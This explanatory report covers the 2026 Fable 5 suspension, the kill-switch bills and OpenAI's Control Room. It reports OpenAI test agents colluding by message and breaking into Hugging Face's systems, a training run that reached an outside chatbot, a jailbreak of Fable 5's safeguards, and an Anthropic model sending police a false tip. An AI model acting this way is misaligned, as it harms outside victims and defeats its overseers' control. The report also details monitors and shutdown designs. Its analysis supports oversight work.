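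Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Businesses that rented Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore access there as quickly as possible.

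### The government's grounds and Anthropic's objections

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

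The government had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. If those safeguards had failed altogether, anyone with an account could have used that ability.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop essentially all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair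 process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which wanted the model restored. The company reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation consider Anthropic's safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this is its own summary of their view. A stop of a few days while officials checked the Amazon report would have been reasonable, like a short hold on a suspicious add-on. Nineteen days is harder to justify when the government has disclosed no specific finding.

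Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale would give governments a clearer basis for deciding when to act, although the companies drafting it also sell the models it would apply to.

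### How a limited order became a total stop

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

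Even a good nationality check might not have satisfied the order, which barred every foreign national. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 300,000 are foreign nationals, and its check identifies 99% of them. The other 3,000 would still have access, in breach of the order. Suspending the service for everyone avoids that risk but cuts off 700,000 people the order does not cover. A company that fears penalties for each breach will probably suspend it anyway.

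Agents make it even harder to sort users by nationality. If an American shop runs a customer-service agent on Fable 5, the person whose nationality matters might be the shop's owner, the employee who maintains the agent or the customer asking about a refund. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls could make another such order less disruptive, but people might have to show a passport to use an AI service.

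The order was also a poor match for the danger, because export controls divide people by nationality and an American could use the technique that caused concern as easily as anyone else. A control on the technique itself resolved the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. The government might have accepted this classifier in place of a ban if it had existed on 12 June, but Anthropic needed about two weeks to develop it with officials and other partners.

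### Businesses with agents on the model

Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption but did not say how many of them ran agents on Fable 5 or how much they lost. The losses were probably modest, because few firms could have come to depend on a model that had been on sale for only three days, and hosts could move their agents to an older Anthropic model. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a government withdrew a model that thousands of shops had used for a year.

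An agent in the middle of a job that Friday evening would have stopped without finishing it. Suppose a clothes shop's agent had cut prices for an evening sale and was due to raise them at midnight. Without a model it could not raise them, and the marketplace would keep selling at the sale price all weekend unless someone noticed. The agent's logins and payment tokens would also stay valid until they expired, which is one reason to give them time limits, as a security specialist recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

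*The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI*, from the consultancy Gartner, warns that a forced shutdown would instantly break an agent tied directly to one company's model, and recommends software that lets a business switch models. This is a forecast prompted by a bill in Congress rather than a report on June's events, and Gartner sells advice on the subject. An agent may also handle prices or refunds differently on a new model, so a business that switches in a hurry could replace a stopped agent with an unreliable one. Unless it has tested the second model beforehand, it may do better to let a person take over for the weekend.

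### Perez's theory of stopping

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping sound like a purely technical problem. He gives the example of a man who became trapped in an escalator at a station in Massachusetts in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The button was there, and anyone was allowed to press it. Stopping an AI model involves more people who may disagree, so Perez proposes four dimensions for analysing any stop:

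| Dimension | What it covers | In June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What someone can stop, how fast, and with what side effects | Anthropic could cut off everyone, but not foreign nationals alone |
| Interruption authority | Who may stop what, and under what conditions | The Commerce Department gave the order on an unstated legal basis |
| Epistemic triggers | What evidence is enough | A report of one bypass |
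| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts | The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger, and no independent body decided |

Perez considers the last of these the heart of the June dispute. He does not treat reopening as a separate dimension, but he thinks current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect the kind of staged return Anthropic made, with new safeguards as evidence.

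He also compares AI agents with older machines. An escalator is usually safe to stop at once. Operators must shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because stopping it abruptly may release the substance they want to contain. Stopping one train affects others on the railway. AI agents can combine these difficulties, and several companies control different parts of each agent. Unlike these machines, a capable agent may also work against the people trying to stop it.

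### Stops in 1,213 recorded incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often harmful AI systems are stopped. He had two language models classify 1,400 incidents and excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental. In 972 (80%) of the remaining 1,213 incidents, the system was not stopped. Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its product, accounted for 76, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. Only 32 were automatic cut-offs inside the system.

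The 80% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a stop counts only if it interrupts the harm. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez records no stop because the harm was already over. The database also over-represents failures, since a stop that prevents any harm may never make the news.

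In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, Perez judged that a stop was possible in principle but that either the legal authority or the technology was missing:

| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 883 | 17.6% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 22.9% | 34 | 25 |
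| Agent | 120 | 31.7% | 5 | 30 |

For agents, then, the technology was usually missing. But only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Six cases are weak evidence about shopping or pricing agents, which a marketplace or bank can often stop with tools it already has.

The classifications themselves are uncertain. Perez gave the same incidents to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and neither saw the other's answers. They agreed on how a system was stopped, if at all, in 80% of cases and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

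Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for how a system was stopped and only 0.32 for feasibility, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The 0.46 implies a chance agreement of about 63%. He resolved the disagreements using rules he had set in advance and decided the hardest cases himself.

Two models can also agree on a wrong answer, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed and corrected five. He had chosen difficult cases, so the error rate across the whole collection is probably lower.

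The division between legal and technical gaps is the least secure result. Perez gives no agreement figure for it, and he counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, although he accepts that no reliable screening for them exists. He found 506 legal gaps and 126 technical ones, so technical gaps would be the majority if more than 190 of the legal gaps were reclassified as technical. The finding that most incidents had no stop is much more secure, because deciding the disputed cases the other way would raise the share from 80% to about 86%.

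### The EU's stop requirement

Perez also surveyed forty sets of AI rules from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, including companies' own policies. Only seven contain binding duties to stop a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

The EU AI Act goes further than most. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system can halt it in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26, a deployer (the person or firm using the system professionally) must suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses certain serious risks. Perez objects that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence is needed or how operation may resume. The Act also does not define "safe state", which would be a problem for a trading agent halfway through a hedge.

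These duties would not apply to most agents in this field. The Act's high-risk category includes hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure, but not ordinary shopping or pricing. An agent that decides whether a customer may pay in instalments could still be high-risk, because it assesses that person's credit.

### Two kill-switch bills in Congress

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. Their companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access or shut the system down. They would also need to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use. Anthropic lacked a control similar to this last one in June, when blocking one pattern of use could have stopped the Amazon researchers' technique without affecting everyone else.

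After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Homeland Security secretary could order a company to act. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would not hold a switch itself, so the company would have to carry out the order. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

Congressman Ted Lieu's summary of the bill, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes orders against systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's wording is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. Qualifying incidents are sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, a loss of human control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The June bypass would probably not have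 qualified, since people had prompted the model to do what it did. But the bill does not change export controls, so the government could still issue another order like the one in June.

A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Businesses that use the model would have no appeal under the bill, though the company would have to notify them where practicable. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, a serious omission after a case in which reopening took 19 days.

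The AI Emergency Button Act, Republican senator John Kennedy's September bill, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Companies would decide whether to use the switch, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). That would avoid another government order on undisclosed grounds, but a company may be slow to withdraw a product that earns it money. Senator Rand Paul objected that a broad mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first.

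Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. On 16 September, Paul's objection blocked Kennedy's attempt to pass the Senate bill without a normal vote, but it did not defeat the bill. The House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wants it passed before the present Congress ends, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). If it does not pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and Lieu joins the House leadership. President Trump could still veto it. Before the midterm elections, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

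The bipartisan Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike the House kill-switch bill, it would let the government act before an incident occurs.

### Whether the rules reach a marketplace operator

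A marketplace that only admits other firms' agents would have almost none of these duties. Under the EU AI Act, it is not the deployer of an agent that a customer or another business sends to it. The House bill covers a company only if it operates a qualifying AI system or a product that incorporates one, offers the technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Amazon does not operate Perplexity's assistant, so the bill would not require Amazon to be able to stop it.

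It is less clear whether the bill would cover a marketplace with its own shopping assistant. Suppose the assistant runs on a qualifying model and helps to sell $600 million of goods, from which the marketplace keeps $60 million in commission. The bill does not specify which figure counts as revenue "from such technology", and only the $600 million is above the threshold. If the marketplace were covered, it would have to be able to switch off its own assistant, but it would gain no new power over anyone else's.

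The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, which its two House sponsors announced on 9 September, is closer to what marketplaces need. WLRN reports that it would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the US government, for guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. These could help a shop recognise an agent and stop it without locking out the customer, but they would not settle whether the shop has a right to refuse the agent. Operators must still rely on their terms of service and older law for that, such as a ruling from 2000 in which eBay used a trespass claim to keep another company's automated crawler off its site.

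## Shutdown controls after the Hugging Face intrusion

A platform may have to stop an agent without knowing who runs it. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, had to do this in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, and the agents searched online for solutions to the test tasks. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack (Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*). Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent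 but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July OpenAI traced the agents to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

### Who could stop the agents

Hugging Face could close its own systems to the agents and replace the stolen credentials, but it could not stop the agents, which ran on OpenAI's computers, and it didn't know whom to ask to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but still could not tell which model was behind them.

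OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. A connection to its own agents emerged three days later, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies had to compare records before either could be confident that they were investigating the same incident.

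A rule that agents must identify themselves, like the one in Amazon's terms, might not have helped much. The agents were using other people's login details, and an agent that does this is unlikely to identify itself honestly. Such rules are more useful with a shopping agent that behaves normally until something goes wrong, because the shop already knows which developer to call.

The week's delay mattered because agents that have lost access to one platform can still do damage elsewhere. Only OpenAI could stop the agents in its tests, and it needed ten days from the first alert to find every copy. The agents set off that alert on 19 July by taking control of parts of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI began its response. It stopped the tests on 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible, but it found another version still running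 and shut it down on 29 July.

### Two earlier chances to stop

OpenAI missed several earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and saw that the agents were messaging one another, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

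On 5 July, after an internal server failed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, made some fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. Resuming the tests was premature, much as it would have been for Knight Capital to restart its router without knowing about the old code.

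OpenAI says that its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight, about a system it expanded after the incident. Alerts were also only part of what was needed, since staff let the test continue in June despite receiving one two weeks before the break-in.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

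OpenAI changed what happens after an alert. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring software that checks a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

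Fortune (2026) reports that the last step in the procedures is an immediate pause, which sounds stricter than OpenAI's own wording that the teams "are expected to pause". People still make that decision, but the August technical report mentions plans for software that would end a test if the people it paged did not respond.

The important change is that on-call staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. This suits research, where a mistaken pause mostly wastes time and computing power. In a marketplace, the same rule would sometimes stop a customer's agent after it had booked a flight but before it had booked a hotel. It might be better to block new purchases and let the agent finish or cancel those it has begun.

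For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July intrusion, the monitoring covers tests and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) when they involve tools. For the more capable Astra, it covers any use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it checks, though the figure varies a lot. If the same proportion applied to the vending agent that used $104 of GPT-6 Sol in a simulated year, monitoring would add about $21.

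The procedure failed in September. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a model in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

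Staff seem to have relied on an automatic stop that didn't work, which may have made them slower to act themselves. The software OpenAI was planning in August might not have helped, because it was meant for cases in which nobody responds to an alert, and here somebody did. Acknowledging an alert shows only that a person has seen it, so a safer design would keep the 30-minute countdown running until that person clears the alert or stops the agent.

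OpenAI then paused training and other work with tools for its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports that a job first registers with Control Room and receives an identification number, which links it to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. To get output from a model, the job sends this number to the inference engine, which runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and refuses the request if a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job.

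OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt model output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". This is the maximum, though some headlines treat it as the time a stop takes. The delay arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions so that it can handle a very large number of requests. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

The job's own code keeps running after the stop but gets no more answers from the model. Control Room therefore works even if that code is faulty or ignores a command to shut down. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI chose this design because researchers write and change their own code all the time, while every request to a model passes through a few central systems. A spending cap enforced by a payment network has the same advantage over one that exists only in an agent's instructions. But Control Room can't take back anything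 the agent has already sent. If a shopping agent had written a simple program to place an order every hour, the program would keep placing orders without the model.

If Control Room fails, all requests to the models fail too, which engineers call failing closed. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models in November and would soon apply to the rest. Failing closed prevents an attacker from escaping the kill switch by disabling it, but in a marketplace, one technical fault could stop every agent. An operator could reduce the disruption by letting agents make small purchases during a short outage, up to a fixed total.

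Control Room also allows a narrower stop than OpenAI managed in July. Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI paused its advanced models in every research run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed the work case by case, and many jobs were still waiting on 18 August. Because Control Room gives each job a number, OpenAI can stop one job and leave the others running if it knows which one is at fault. The Insider adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system, a sensible precaution given that it found a stray version on 29 July.

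Control Room does not cover customers' agents. Raj reports that the systems serving OpenAI's customers are more centralised and already have their own tools for taking a model down, so the 35-second limit does not show how quickly OpenAI could stop a shopping agent. All the evidence for the limit comes from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

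For long tasks, OpenAI describes a gentler control that is closer to what a marketplace customer needs. A monitor follows the whole session, pauses it if the agent seems to be getting round a limit set by the user, and lets the user resume after a false alarm. This works well if the user would bear the loss, but it protects a shop or another customer less, because the user may be happy with what the agent is doing.

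### What each minute costs

Suppose a faulty shopping agent places 20 orders of $50 a minute, so it spends $1,000 a minute. If staff take the full 30 minutes to decide whether an alert is real, the agent spends $30,000 in that time. If a stop takes 35 seconds to carry out, the agent spends about $583 before it takes effect. These are two stages of the same intervention, and both come after detection:

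Money spent = $1,000 × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to carry out)

The table applies OpenAI's time limits to this invented agent.

| Situation | Detect | Decide | Carry out | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every limit used in full | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | $60,583 |
| The monitor orders the stop itself | 30 minutes | None | 35 seconds | $30,583 |
| The same, with faster detection | 1 minute | None | 35 seconds | $1,583 |

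Cutting the last stage from 35 seconds to zero would save at most $583. Detecting the problem in one minute instead of 30 would save $29,000. A delay like September's between the acknowledged alert and the stop would cost $150,000, however fast the switch was.

The real detection time could be longer than 30 minutes, because OpenAI's target starts when the monitoring system detects a concern, not when the agent first does something wrong. Software that searches for data theft and sabotage may not flag an agent that buys the wrong size of shoe 20 times a minute. A $2,000 spending cap would stop this agent after two minutes, even if nobody noticed the fault.

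### Kill switches for sale

Businesses that don't build their own models can buy kill switches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* names Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the developers. CrowdStrike, a security company, also helped OpenAI investigate the July intrusion. The term "kill switch" covers quite different controls, which may cut off an agent's access to its model, block its requests to other software, or refuse it new login tokens.

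Cutting off an agent's model has much the same effect as Control Room, except that the host may be able to connect the agent to another model.

Blocking requests requires a gateway, software that sits between the agent and the services it uses. MuleSoft sells gateways that companies use to control traffic between their business systems. A gateway can refuse an agent's next order, and it can block one agent or one kind of request from every agent. It has no effect on an agent that can reach the shop by another route, such as an ordinary browser.

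An identity provider such as Okta can refuse to issue new tokens. If it can do no more than that, the agent can keep using its current token until it expires. The agent that spends $1,000 a minute could then spend another $60,000 if its token has an hour left, or $5,000 if it has five minutes left. Cancelling the current token is much faster but, as with a signed mandate, works only if the shop checks that the token is still valid.

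| What the switch cuts off | Usual scope | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | One agent, or every agent on the account | Orders already sent; simple programs the agent has started |
| Requests through a gateway | One agent or one kind of request | Anything that reaches the shop by another route |
| New tokens | One agent's logins, if it has its own credentials | Sessions and tokens that are still valid |

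Any of these switches can be triggered manually by a person or automatically by a rule, and this difference may matter more than the point at which the switch cuts the agent off. A gateway that blocks a request in a fraction of a second is of little use at 3 a.m. if the person who must approve the block is asleep. A vendor that advertises an instant stop may be counting only the time after approval.

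Buyers can check such claims with what Homeland Security News Wire calls a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then confirms that they have stopped and can no longer reach its systems. The News Wire recommends testing agents while they work as a team, because the July agents did things together that a test of one agent might have missed. A shop could run the drill with a small budget and its own products, and count the orders that arrive after the stop command.

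### The October guidance

On 16 October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order told agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The practices are voluntary, unlike the duties in the kill-switch bills before Congress.

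The agencies recommend building ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their restrictions. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should have shutdown policies for unintended activity and for monitors that fail or are tampered with. They should preserve enough of the model and its environment to investigate. Before restarting agents, they should check that monitoring, network restrictions and shutdown controls all work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk. OpenAI could have used such a checklist before it resumed its tests on 7 July.

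National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator has set. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example, so an agent that overspends on its own initiative could qualify. An agent that overspends because of a prompt injection would not, because the agencies treat the attacker's text as an instruction. The distinction may help researchers who study why agents misbehave, but it makes little difference to a shop with hundreds of unwanted orders, which has to stop the agent either way and may not learn the cause until later.

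TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* objects that the document is written mainly for developers and leaves out the organisations their agents break into. Hugging Face was not training or testing the agents that attacked it. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that security agencies from the United States and four allied countries published broader guidance in May, with more than 100 recommendations for organisations that build, deploy or operate agents. But a marketplace that only receives other people's agents does not fit easily into that group either.

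TechRadar's author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, also criticises the October document's monitoring advice to developers, which covers the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts on other companies' systems. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the July events support his point, because matching credentials led OpenAI and Hugging Face to each other. He recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credential and keeping activity records where the agent can't alter them.

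He also gives examples of how long agents' actions can go unnoticed or unreported. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia that went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Only the first figure measures detection time alone, since a company may know about a breach well before it confirms it or notifies the victim. Still, when delays are this long, the difference between a 35-second and a 35-minute shutdown hardly matters.

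A marketplace has an advantage over the organisations in these examples because it already records every order, payment and refund. It can look for an account placing 20 identical orders a minute without knowing anything about the model behind them, and suspend the account while it tries to find out whose agent it is.

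## Proposed circuit breakers for markets of AI agents

Suspending one account does little when thousands of agents, each behaving sensibly, cause trouble together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give an example from markets such as home energy. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and shopping agents move a large share of customers to it at once. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, which does the same. Every account involved looks normal. Reid and colleagues and a group at Google DeepMind have each proposed circuit breakers that respond to the behaviour of the whole market.

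### Signals, responses and review

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the possibility that many specialised agents working together could match a general-purpose AI before any single agent does. It proposes that such agents trade in a sandbox, a market whose operator controls every connection to the outside world. The market's circuit breakers would monitor signals such as the three below, which are listed with illustrative explanations.

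| Signal | What might be wrong | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents suddenly trade with one another far more often | A loop in which agents keep reacting to each other | A holiday sale |
| One group of agents takes over a resource | An attempt to corner the supply | A large customer with a large order |
| New tools appear unusually quickly | Agents are gaining abilities that nobody has reviewed | A popular software release |

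The mildest responses would be to raise the cost of transactions or limit requests from particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market. The strongest would be to pause all "non-essential" agent activity throughout the system. Tomašev and colleagues do not define "non-essential", but it would make sense to let agents cancel orders and complete purchases they had already started.

Suppose each message between agents normally costs one cent, and the price rises to ten cents during an alert. An agent that needs 40 messages to buy shoes would pay $4 instead of 40 cents, while one stuck in a loop of 10,000 messages an hour would pay $1,000 an hour instead of $100. The higher fee would slow the looping agent only if it takes costs into account or has a limited budget. Tomašev and colleagues compare such fees to taxes on financial transactions and accept that they have downsides.

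A halt would automatically send the anomaly for analysis, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified it and, if necessary, contained it. A 15-minute halt on a US stock exchange, by contrast, ends whether or not anyone knows why prices fell. Waiting for a diagnosis would have helped OpenAI in July, when it restarted its tests too soon. But the proposal sets no time limit, so an unexplained anomaly might keep a market closed for days. An operator could instead reopen with low rate limits while the investigation continues.

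Stopping an agent may also leave its helpers running. If a purchasing agent has three other agents finding and ordering parts, they may keep ordering after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every task that one agent delegates to another.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes three layers of oversight for individual agents. AI overseers would enforce basic rules and flag suspicious activity. A second layer of automated systems could then place a temporary hold on an account or transaction while gathering evidence. Human experts would review only the most complex, unfamiliar or serious cases.

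Holding one transaction is much less disruptive than holding the whole account. If one of a café's 30 orders looks suspicious, the other 29 can still arrive. The main weakness is that an automated overseer may be as lenient as the agents it oversees, as the AI manager of Anthropic's office shop was.

### Mandatory delays

Reid and colleagues would also require a delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, to give suppliers, regulators and other agents time to respond. If 100,000 energy customers used agents that checked prices every ten minutes and switched immediately, they could in principle all change supplier 144 times a day. With a one-day delay, they could change only once a day, and a supplier that received 100,000 requests could announce that it had room for 20,000.

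A delay could make matters worse if agents cannot see one another's pending requests. They might all choose today's cheapest supplier, and their requests would go through together tomorrow, when its price has already risen. The delay is more likely to calm the market if the operator publishes the number of pending requests and lets agents withdraw theirs.

Reid and colleagues separately propose a clearance period after two agents make a deal and before it becomes final. In their example, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then notices that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A clearance period would give the company time to cancel.

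Neither measure suits every purchase. A day's wait hardly matters for an energy contract, but a trading agent halfway through a hedge can't wait that long. Clearance periods also burden sellers, who have to reserve stock for deals that may fall through. Many online shops already have a gap between order and dispatch, which could serve as a clearance period at little extra cost.

### Experiments with language-model agents

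Researchers have tested a trading halt on simulated traders that imitate how language models make decisions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) first reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents. None could halt trading without querying the language model, and none of the released code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. The researchers then measured how three models traded after one fake headline and four real hoaxes. They put populations of simple agents that imitated these models' decisions into a simulated market and recorded when the agents caused or worsened a flash crash.

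The researchers then switched on the missing controls and the trading pause used by US exchanges. This is the closest experiment to the proposals, but the agents all traded the same stock, so it tested an exchange-style halt. It cannot show whether a breaker based on transaction counts would work in a shop that sells thousands of different products.

*TradeGauntlet* (2026) tested milder controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model received market data once a minute for 12 minutes and replied with orders. Neither model set off a conduct alert when the task was simply to buy. In the market-making task, which required continuously offering both to buy and to sell, some new orders matched the model's own waiting orders. Regulators watch for these self-trades because they can give a false impression of activity.

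Order gates, which check each order before it reaches the market, eliminated these alerts. Sonnet's alert rate fell by 0.19 (uncertainty range 0.09 to 0.31). A reminder reduced the rate by 0.11 without detectably changing how many orders Sonnet filled. A third control, a price response, had no detectable effect on either model's alerts and slightly reduced how much Haiku bought. These results are further evidence for enforcing limits outside the agent, although the gates checked individual orders and did not halt the market.

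Other experiments study how agents behave in markets without testing ways to stop them. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which agents for invented customers and businesses find one another, ask questions, negotiate and trade. It measures how much both sides gain and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. Researchers could run the same market with and without a circuit breaker to see how much harm it prevents and how many good purchases it blocks.

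*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) repeated classic economics experiments with language models in place of people. In a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers, prices took longer than with people to approach the level that balances supply and demand, or never reached it, so the goods were less likely to go to those who valued them most. Markets of agents may therefore need longer than human markets to find a sensible price after a halt. The models also differed widely, so thresholds that suit one may not suit another.

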